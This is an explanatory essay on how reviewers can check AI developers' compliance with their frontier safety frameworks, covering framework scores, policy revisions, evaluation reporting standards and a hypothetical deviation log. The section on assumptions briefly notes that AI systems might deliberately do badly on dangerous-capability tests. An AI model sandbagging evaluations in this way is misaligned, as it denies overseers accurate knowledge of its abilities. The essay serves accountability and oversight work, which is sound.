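*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of this kind, carried out for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, what safeguards it plans, and who makes and checks the decisions. The researchers published all 780 scores, each with the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

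The scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", which is the score of a hypothetical company that adopts the best practice among the twelve on every criterion, was 54%.

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Safeguards | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
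| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The four areas seem to be weighted equally, since their ceilings average 53.75%. Governance has the highest ceiling and the largest gap. The researchers suggest that companies can copy governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may still need to be developed. If so, weak governance is harder to excuse than weak analysis. Yet the median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

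Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Commitments worded this way may specify a trigger, but they don't require any action, so a developer that briefly considers a pause and then continues has not deviated from them. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, so a reviewer can't tell what evidence would show that a threshold had been crossed.

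Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than for outsiders to hold them to account. They accept that some vagueness may be practical while the science is uncertain, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

The researchers also acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what companies do, that they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves subjective judgment. The first limit matters most to a compliance reviewer, because a company could test its models thoroughly under a vague framework or ignore a detailed one. A high score mainly means that there is more to check. The scores also date quickly. Anthropic's 34% describes the policy before its February 2026 rewrite, which removed some commitments and added others,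 so the score doesn't apply to the current text.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several of the frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. OpenAI's exception for careless competitors is one example. To use it, OpenAI must meet the condition on overall risk, stay more protective than the competitor, "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done, and share information to support its claim to be more protective.

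These conditions prevent some kinds of race to the bottom. Suppose that two developers have safeguards worth 8 on a scale of 10, and that a third, whose framework has no such clause, releases a similar model with safeguards worth 3. The first two may now weaken their safeguards towards 3 but must stay above it. They can't keep weakening them in turn, because neither may drop below the other. The least careful developer therefore sets the minimum for the others. The condition on overall risk may not help much, because once criminals can use the third developer's model, another model with slightly better safeguards adds little to the danger.

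OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce this. A reviewer should therefore look for comparisons with competitors in the reasoning behind a release, even if OpenAI has never said that it was using the exception.

An appendix to Anthropic's policy covers three situations involving competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay as needed until its protections match or exceed theirs. If a single competitor adopts a significantly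 better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

These commitments leave out the situation that probably worries most people, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case Anthropic is not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither promise to delay applies. The promises also cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model that could help design biological weapons but not automate research would trigger neither promise, however dangerous it was. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but this wording doesn't require it to act.

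The triggers are also almost impossible for outsiders to verify, and even Anthropic expects to often lack the information to know whether they apply. Its reporting duty is easier to check. If the company believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by what competitors are doing, it must compare its abilities and safeguards with theirs in its risk report. It must also explain there how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

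### Telling a revision from a breach

A revision changes what a developer must do from then on. If the developer failed to do something the old clause required before the change took effect, that still counts as a deviation. The reviewer therefore has to compare the date the duty fell due with the date of the change. Anthropic's policy is the best one to practise on because it has the fullest public history. The last column of this table is a judgment about each revision's main effect.

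| Version | In force from | Main change | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy | |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Broader requirements replaced some fixed tests and margins | Looser on methods, tighter on internal review |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds, and no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | More insiders excluded from a security standard | Looser |
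| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrite without the commitment to pause | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over external review | Tighter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower reading of automated research, and disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

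Anthropic itself reported the clearest deviations. When it published version 2.0 of its policy, it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls. It had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy, which on one reading also required a change to the policy. Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one area of risk, the tests were not designed to establish the promised safety margin, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in model scale. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk.

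Version 2.0 then lengthened the interval to six months, settled the ambiguity about the autonomy tests and dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic argued that the three-month deadline had pushed teams towards frequent tests instead of thorough ones, and that the three extra days had allowed better elicitation. The evaluations were still late under the rule in force at the time.

The promise to define the next level's tests in advance is a harder case, because it fell due when Anthropic developed, rather than released, models at the current level. Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released with its third level of protections, came out in May 2025, after the company had disavowed the promise. But if Anthropic had developed a model at that level before the change, the duty may have fallen due first. An outsider would need the company's training and testing dates to find out. According to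 the changelog, Anthropic also stopped using the levels to classify models in October 2024 and applied them only to safeguards, so it is not obvious what a "model at the current level" was by March 2025. Anthropic gave a related reason for dropping the promise, saying that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, shortly before the release of Opus 4. The third-level security standard already exempted Anthropic from protecting against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. To release Opus 4 under version 2.1, Anthropic would have needed protection against some of these people. Because the change took effect before the release, it was a revision rather than a breach, but its timing gives reviewers reason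 to examine Anthropic's justification closely.

Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal the model. The second point is reasonable, but one objection to the first is that a single insider who stole the weights and published them would also give everyone an unguarded model. Whether the change was justified depends on how likely such a theft was, and Anthropic gave no figure for that.

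Version 3.0 made the largest change by removing the commitment to pause, which, according to GovAI, had been part of every version since 2023. In version 2.2, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause because it feared having to stop while less careful companies continued, though it said this had not yet happened. If so, the commitment had not yet required a pause in the situation Anthropic feared, and removing it was a revision rather than a breach. But two weeks before version 3.0, the company had written that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated research. A reviewer can fairly ask whether Anthropic changed the rule because it was about to become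 harder to follow.

Since then, Anthropic has kept changing how it defines that threshold. One way to reach it is for AI progress to double in speed, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Version 3.0 left unclear whether this meant researchers' productivity or overall progress in AI capabilities, and version 3.1 specified the second. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a baseline year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the speed would fit two such years of progress into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling research inputs would not necessarily have this effect.

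In version 3.4, Anthropic also decided that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only keep progress constant when it would otherwise have slowed sharply, since the trend might continue without speeding up. This reading is defensible, but it affects other parts of the policy. The same threshold defines a "highly capable" model, so it also determines when Anthropic must obtain an external review of a heavily redacted risk report and when its promises to delay for safety apply. Changing one definition can therefore loosen clauses whose wording stays the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report, which is a useful place to start looking for such effects.

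### Should promises be revisable?

Karnofsky argues for treating commitments as early drafts and against rigid promises, which can bind companies to act badly. Anthropic's first year offers some support. Strict deadlines led to hurried tests, and the company came to think that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or raise alarms too early. On this view, a company that could never revise its framework would either follow bad rules or write very cautious ones from the start. According to GovAI's analysis, the original policy committed Anthropic to updating it regularly, so Anthropic never presented the text as permanent.

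This argument is stronger for methods than for outcomes. A company may discover that a three-month interval is too short, but this gives it no reason to accept a higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also dropped the pause because of the prospect of careless competitors, not because of a discovery about testing, and the policy already had an exception for such competitors. A footnote in versions 2.0 to 2.2 said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation. Version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause and its exception with the narrower commitments in the appendix on competitors. Anthropic might reply that a close race with careless competitors is now normal, so the exception would have applied most of the time.

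Critics worry less about any single change than about how the freedom to revise a promise reduces its value. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Without a changelog that gives reasons, they argue, outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from a lowering of standards. Anthropic publishes such a changelog, so it does better than this criticism suggests. But giving reasons only partly addresses the concern, because the public still can't rely on a promise that a company can drop whenever keeping it becomes difficult.

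Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its framework, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. A notice period of, say, three months for any change that loosens a duty would give them time to object and make it much harder to revise a rule for the sake of a model that is nearly ready. The company could still correct its mistakes, and it could tighten its rules at once.

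### A second framework for the law

Legislation could make it harder for developers to abandon their promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

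Developers have responded by writing separate documents for the law. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a Frontier Compliance Framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that in October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of being the first company to create such a weaker alternative, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Calvin also criticised version 3.0 of the scaling policy for abandoning the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Amodei replied to Calvin's broader criticism of the company and cited SB 53 among the steps Anthropic had taken for safety to its own disadvantage.

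OpenAI has a similar arrangement. When it published its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Promising more than the law requires is fine, but the risk is that a company makes its strongest promises in the document that is hardest to enforce.

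A reviewer therefore has to record which document each clause comes from, and which version. For example, Anthropic's 30-day deadline for analysing risky internal models is in its voluntary policy. If Calvin is right about the compliance framework, that framework contains no binding equivalent, and missing the deadline might reduce trust in Anthropic without leading to a fine.

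## What the record of an evaluation must show

Once a reviewer knows which clauses applied, they have to find out what the assessors did. Most of the evidence is in documents that the developer writes and often does not share.

| Document | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | What the team meant to do, and which results it would have found alarming | Without a reliable date, the team could have written it afterwards |
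| Run logs | Which model the team tested, when, how often and with what settings | Usually confidential, and seldom explain why a method changed |
| System card | What the developer told the public about one model | The developer chooses what to include |
| Risk report | How the developer argued from its results to an acceptable risk | May appear months after the decision in question |
| Internal reviews | Who knew of a problem, who objected and who approved | Outsiders rarely see them |

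The documents are most useful when read together. For example, a reviewer might see nothing unusual in a system card that reports one attempt per question unless they had also read a plan that called for ten. They could then use the run logs to find out when the team changed its method, and might learn why from the internal reviews. These reviews can be formal, like the recommendations of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, or informal, like Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6.

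Outsiders usually have only the public documents, so several groups have drawn up standards for what developers should report in them.

### Plans made before testing

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 items that a system card should report about chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A card earns one point for each item it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies, based only on information in the card itself. The score measures the reporting and not the tests, so a card that clearly describes a bad test can earn full marks.

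Two of the items concern timing. The card should state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose those scores before or after running the test. It should also state what evidence would have changed the overall conclusion, and whether the developer had registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In one hypothetical example, a developer tells the British and American government institutes beforehand that meeting three of five conditions would move its model into a higher risk tier. The developer may still change its interpretation later if it discloses the change. A developer that admits to choosing its thresholds afterwards also seems to satisfy the first item, so a reviewer should read the developer's answer, not just the score for that item.

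*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding checklist, derived from 52 papers on AI evaluation. Developers should register one plan before they build a test and another after building it but before running it. The second plan should contain the hypotheses, thresholds, decision rules and the results that the developer commits to reporting. If the developer departs from the plan, it should record when and why.

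Some plans have to stay secret because they contain dangerous material or because future models might learn the answers. Ghosh and colleagues mention publishing a hash of the plan, a short code computed from the file. The hash does not reveal the plan, but changing a single character of the plan would change it. If the developer publishes the hash before testing and later shows the plan to a reviewer, the reviewer can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the plan. A dishonest developer could still publish hashes of several plans and later reveal the most convenient one, so the reviewer should ask to see the plan behind every hash.

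### What the team ran

The same model can get very different scores depending on the method. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 critique, gives the example of Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability. The company first reported a score of about 0.15, then later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

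Anthropic once planned to give a model ten attempts at a task and count a single success as a pass, because it expected that a model that succeeded even once could easily be improved. AI Lab Watch found that Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their models only one attempt on AI research tasks. This deviated from the framework in force only if that framework required more attempts, but readers need to know how many attempts were allowed in either case.

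The record must also show the format of the questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses a virology test that exists in two versions. OpenAI used the version in which each question has a single correct answer, and its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version in which the model has to pick out all the correct answers. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so OpenAI's version had probably become too easy to show the improvement. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's system card came out, so OpenAI had not ignored its advice.

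Several STREAM items cover choices like these. The developer should explain any change to the test designers' recommended method and, if it used only some of the questions, how it selected them. It should identify the model version it tested and, if that was not the released version, estimate how much the two differ in ability. It should also describe the prompts, tools and computing limits, give the number of runs, and report results under other conditions or say that it tested none. The requirement to report on other conditions makes it harder to publish only the most reassuring result.

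Under STREAM, the card should also state how long the safety team had to interpret the results before release and describe any notable disagreements about them. McCaslin and colleagues regard a few hours or days as a sign of haste.

Ghosh and colleagues add that developers should disclose whether they tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results. They also want developers to keep complete run logs, including failures and retries, so a third party can reconstruct the test.

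None of the STREAM items requires a developer to compare its tests with its framework. A card could satisfy all 28 items while describing a test that fell short of what the developer promised in its framework, so the reviewer has to make that comparison separately.

### Results with and without safeguards

Refusals can make a model look much less capable than it is. A model that refuses 40% of the questions and answers 75% of the rest correctly scores 45%, but it might score 75% without the refusals.

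Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore argue that companies should report both results. Testing without safeguards gives an estimate of the harm that could follow if they failed, while testing with them shows how well they work against known attacks. The right response depends on the combination:

| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model complies with dangerous requests |
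|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe to release, but future models need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe behind a restricted interface, if the weights are secure | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

They illustrated this with four models of the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. They then measured compliance with 39 questions that were more openly dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% of the chemistry questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied about as rarely as o1 but scored only 55% on chemistry, so neither measure alone would have distinguished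 all three models.

A developer might object that it needs only one good argument for safety. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, it hardly matters whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that its refusals are still evidence of whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable successor. This is a good reason to run the second test, but it does not show that the current release is any less safe. Another objection is that someone could steal an unguarded version, a risk Bowen and colleagues would address by restricting access. This objection has less force for OpenAI, which already promises in its framework to test a version that almost never refuses.

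McCaslin and colleagues point out that removing safeguards can damage a model's performance, and that OpenAI found one of its models did better on two chemical and biological tests with safeguards than without. Reviewers should therefore not assume that the unguarded version always scores higher.

### Who tested, and on what assumptions

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting who the assessors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. It also recommends giving the justification for these choices, the assumptions behind them and their limitations.

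A review scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, by developers and outside assessors, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports did fairly well on limitations, with an average of 1.30, and on the scope of the tests, with 1.25. They did much worse on access and resources, with 0.35, and on the selection and payment of assessors, with 0.15. Only seven reports specified the assessors' access or resources, so readers of most of the reports could not tell how much time the assessors had. Only three covered selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these mostly described the people recruited for comparison with the model, not the assessors.

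Leaving access and resources out of an evaluation report seldom breaks a rule, because few rules require reporting them. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies and found that only two called for it. None of the six company policies did.

Assumptions need separate attention because they connect a test result to a conclusion about risk. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three behind any claim that tests have shown an existing model to be safe: the assessors considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, a model that fails the test is also unable to do the dangerous task, and the elicitation was good enough. Predictions about future models depend on seven more, including that warning signs will appear early enough for the developer to stop.

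Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and third-party experts to review the justifications. They say development should halt if the justifications are inadequate. They think developers may be able to justify the first three assumptions for misuse by people, but see no clear way to do so for AI systems acting on their own, which might find routes to harm that people miss or deliberately do badly on tests. Since they believe many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, a regulator who applied their rule strictly might halt a lot of development.

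A reviewer can use the list without accepting the rule. For example, if a team replaces a laboratory study with a written quiz, its conclusion depends on the assumption that a model which fails the quiz could not help someone in a laboratory. The team should defend that assumption when it makes the change.

### How real reports compare

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used STREAM to score three system cards from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 items they counted, eight were fully satisfied by at least one card, and another eight were partly satisfied by at least one. No card even partly satisfied the other seven, which included giving example questions, describing the elicitation in detail, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

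Each test scored lower on its own than this combined result. OpenAI's card at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were not neutral about its value, but they sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams and considered any disagreements before finalizing the scores. They had also chosen unusually detailed cards. Some other companies had published no card for their flagship models, or had included too little about these tests for a comparison, so the industry as a whole would probably have scored lower.

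AI Lab Watch complained that OpenAI and Anthropic did not explain why their results indicated safety. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. o3 did well on one of the four biology tests in its system card and matched or beat human experts on the other three, but OpenAI did not say why these results fell short of the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it declared one of its biology tests saturated. It later reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on that test, without mentioning the earlier statement.

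Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of at least one test, though.

AI Lab Watch's critique is convincing about the missing explanations, but it does not show that the models were dangerous. In one of its examples, other researchers used better elicitation to raise a Meta model's score on one set of cybersecurity tests from 5% to 100%, but AI Lab Watch still concluded that the model lacked dangerous abilities. It also says it cherry-picked its examples of poor elicitation because the public information did not allow a systematic analysis.

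These findings describe 2025, when some major models had no system card. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. OpenAI released its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra with the model, but publishing promptly does not by itself answer the complaints. A reviewer of a 2026 card should still check whether it states what result would have changed the conclusion, how many attempts the model had, and which version the team tested.

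Broader evidence from June 2026 suggests that evaluation records still often lack basic details. Ghosh and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks and found no link to a registered plan for any of the benchmarks. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outside party reported results for the same model and benchmark, developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while outsiders supplied 17% on average. The collection draws largely on leaderboards and testing software, so it may miss details that developers published only in system cards. It also has no field for deviations from a plan, because its designers included only information likely to appear in published documents.

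### What developers can reasonably withhold

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. A description of a successful jailbreak or a correct answer about a pathogen could help criminals. Published test questions may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well without having the ability being tested. Elicitation methods can also be commercially valuable.

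The reasons for withholding details of an evaluation mostly apply to the content of the test. They are much weaker for facts that reveal a deviation from the plan, such as when the team changed its method, who approved the change, how many attempts the model had and which version the team tested. Publishing these facts would not give away the test answers or help anyone build a weapon.

When test content is sensitive, a developer can often publish part of it. OpenAI has published biological test questions with sensitive parts redacted, and Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one example question carries much less risk of leakage than publishing a whole test. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving any withheld details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and including its statement in the system card. A card that does this is not marked down for omitting the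 details.

Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies should at least disclose whether a model crossed each threshold, even if they withhold the score. Withholding the score protects secrets well, but readers can't tell a narrow miss from a wide one, and assessors' judgment matters most in narrow misses. Bowen and colleagues would also give the full methods and results to government institutes, which would publish summaries. A third party's statement is more useful if it lists the documents and logs it is based on, because "experts reviewed our methods" could mean that they read the run logs or that they sat through a presentation.

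### A deviation log

A hypothetical case shows what a good record would contain. In its framework, a developer promises to test the final version of each model with the strongest elicitation methods it knows, and to have a safety committee review the results before release. The test plan, dated 2 March, specifies 200 written questions about laboratory problems, with ten attempts at each. A question counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, and a score of 60% triggers a laboratory study. The team begins testing on 10 March and reports a score of 53%, so it does not run the study.

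| Planned | Done | When and why | Approved by | Likely effect on the score | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions | 180 questions | 9 March: 20 questions had leaked into the training data | Head of testing | Lower but more accurate | The number of questions, but not the leak |
| Ten attempts per question | One attempt | 11 March, after 40 questions: to save time | Head of testing | Much lower | The number of attempts, if the system card gives it |
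| Final version of the model | Version from 20 February | 12 March, after testing: no time to repeat the tests | Safety committee | Probably lower | The version, if the card gives it |
| Five days for the committee to review results | Two days | 16 March: the release date was fixed | Chief executive | None, but mistakes are easier to miss | The dates, if the card gives them |

The first change is an ordinary use of discretion, since the framework does not specify the number of questions and the reason for the change is good. The third is a clear deviation, even with the committee's approval, unless the framework allows the committee to grant exceptions. The fourth departs from the plan but not from the framework, which requires a review without saying how long it should take.

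The second change is the most serious. It is also a deviation if ten attempts per question was among the strongest methods the company knew, which is hard to deny because the company's own plan specified it. In the run logs, the model attempted each of the first 40 questions ten times and solved 28 of them (70%), but it solved only 21 (53%) on the first attempt. The planned method might therefore have put the model well above the 60% trigger. Forty questions are too few to be sure, since the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, but the team could find out by running the other 140 questions as planned.

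The head of testing might reply that a novice could not tell which of ten answers was right, so a single attempt is more realistic. That argument is reasonable, and choosing a single attempt would have been legitimate before testing began. But the reason recorded in the log is saving time, and by 11 March the results under the planned method already looked alarming. The reviewer should find out whether the head of testing had seen them.

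If the system card gave only the model's score of 53% on 180 questions, an outsider could not discover any of this. With the plan and the number of attempts, they could at least identify the second change and ask about it. An insider should also check the log against the run logs, since a team that wants to hide a change can leave it out of the log.

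## Checking whether the promised tests were run

Once a reviewer has the clauses and the record, they can ask five questions about each promised test. The order matters because the other questions are pointless if the test is missing, whereas a hurried test may still be informative.

| Question | Typical shortcut | Likely effect | Trace in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the team run the test? | Drop it or substitute an easier one | A danger goes unmeasured | The framework or plan names a test that the system card omits |
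| Did it meet the deadline? | Finish late | None on the score, but people may already be using the model | Dates of this round and the last one |
| Did it test the released version? | Reuse results from an earlier version | Usually too low a score, because later training tends to add ability | Model names in the run logs |
| Did it use the promised elicitation? | Allow one attempt, few tools or short answers | Too low a score | Settings, number of attempts, answers that stop at the length limit |
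| Did it have enough time? | Compress the schedule | Too low a score, and more undetected errors | Start and end dates, late changes of method |

Most of these shortcuts lower the score, which makes a model look safer on a test of dangerous ability. They therefore matter most when the model scored just below the level that would cause alarm.

Teams can also depart from their test plan by accident. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a large experiment on testing methods, Gringras (2026) had to discard 2,000 responses because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. A reviewer would find such a mistake in the run logs and probably nowhere else.

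### Anthropic's first-year review

Anthropic judged that the four shortfalls it reported in October 2024 all posed minimal risk, but some of its reasons are better than others.

The three-day delay is the easiest to excuse, since three days hardly matter unless a more capable model appears in the meantime. The deadline was also ambiguous. One participant in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* read the old policy as requiring Anthropic to complete each round of tests within three months of completing the last, and thought the new policy was meant to specify when a round must start. The same tests could meet one of these deadlines and miss the other, so a reviewer should record when each round started and when it finished.

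Anthropic said the autonomy tests it had replaced were placeholders. It believed the new tests better measured the policy's benchmark, which was tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A reviewer could check whether the substitution made the assessment more lenient by giving some models both sets of tasks. If models that fail the new tasks often succeed at the old ones, it did.

The missing elicitation is more serious. Some tests did not give the model repeated attempts (best-of-N) or ask it to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low, and said its internal Capability Report had disclosed the gaps. In a shorter post, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic wrote that standard techniques might have produced "slightly better model performance" and that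 its models were still sufficiently far from the thresholds.

This is a good argument if the distance was large, because a few extra points make no difference to a model that is 40 points short. But Anthropic had measured the distance partly with the weaker methods, so the argument assumes some of what it needs to prove. The company could have settled the matter by repeating the affected tests with the missing techniques. The results could have affected deployment, because a clause of the old policy, quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, required Anthropic to stop deploying a model to new customers if it learned that better elicitation would have revealed the dangerous abilities.

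The fourth shortfall concerned the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic explained that it could not confidently predict the abilities of a model that much larger with its techniques, so its teams had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered this acceptable as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. The company had promised something it did not know how to do. The shorter post mentions the other three shortfalls but not this one.

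Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. Only better tracking makes the tests more reliable. Greater flexibility reduces the number of deviations partly by permitting what used to count as deviations. Still, the company deserves credit for publishing these shortfalls, most of which outsiders would have struggled to discover. Its elicitation also seems to have improved. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises "strong elicitation" in Anthropic's tests of automated AI research and of scheming, but not in its biological or cybersecurity tests.

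### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Developers often update a model after testing it, and must then decide whether the old results still apply. On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends much more computing power on each answer. Google announced in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

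Google published no safety results with the update. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), then in force, required a further risk assessment if a new version had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project, which tracks such commitments, asked Google about this. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional safety evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

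According to Zvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google corrected its initial statement to say that the framework did not technically require more tests, but that it had run some anyway and would soon share the results. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it emerged that the new Deep Think had been running on that model. Users had therefore been using an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to its predecessor's evaluation.

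The jump from 31.1% to 84.6% compares a new model in a powerful mode with an old model in its standard mode. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* gives the score of an earlier Deep Think preview, which allows a fairer comparison:

| ARC-AGI-2 score | Standard mode | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 84.6% |

The new model added 46 points in standard mode and 39.5 in Deep Think, while Deep Think added 14 points to the old model and 7.5 to the new one. Most of the gain therefore came from the change of model, which Google had left out of its first answer. The clause covered performance in general, so although abstract puzzles don't measure dangerous ability, it is hard to see how a gain this large could be immaterial.

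Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". Google concluded that the model had not reached any critical capability level. It had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the alert thresholds in other areas. On a set of AI research tasks, its average score was 1.27 on a scale adjusted for human performance, up from 1.04. In one of these tasks, it cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Google said the average was below the alert threshold, but the card does not give the threshold's value.

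These results are reassuring about the danger, but they do not show whether Google complied, because the card gives no dates for the tests. If Google finished the full evaluation before 12 February, it complied with the clause and was only slow to publish. If it ran only lighter checks before the update and the full evaluation afterwards, users received a much stronger model before the assessment was complete. Even then, Google could argue that it complied, because the clause set no deadline for updates and another sentence in the framework allowed the company to skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". A reviewer would need the run logs and the record of who decided that the old assessment was still appropriate, and when.

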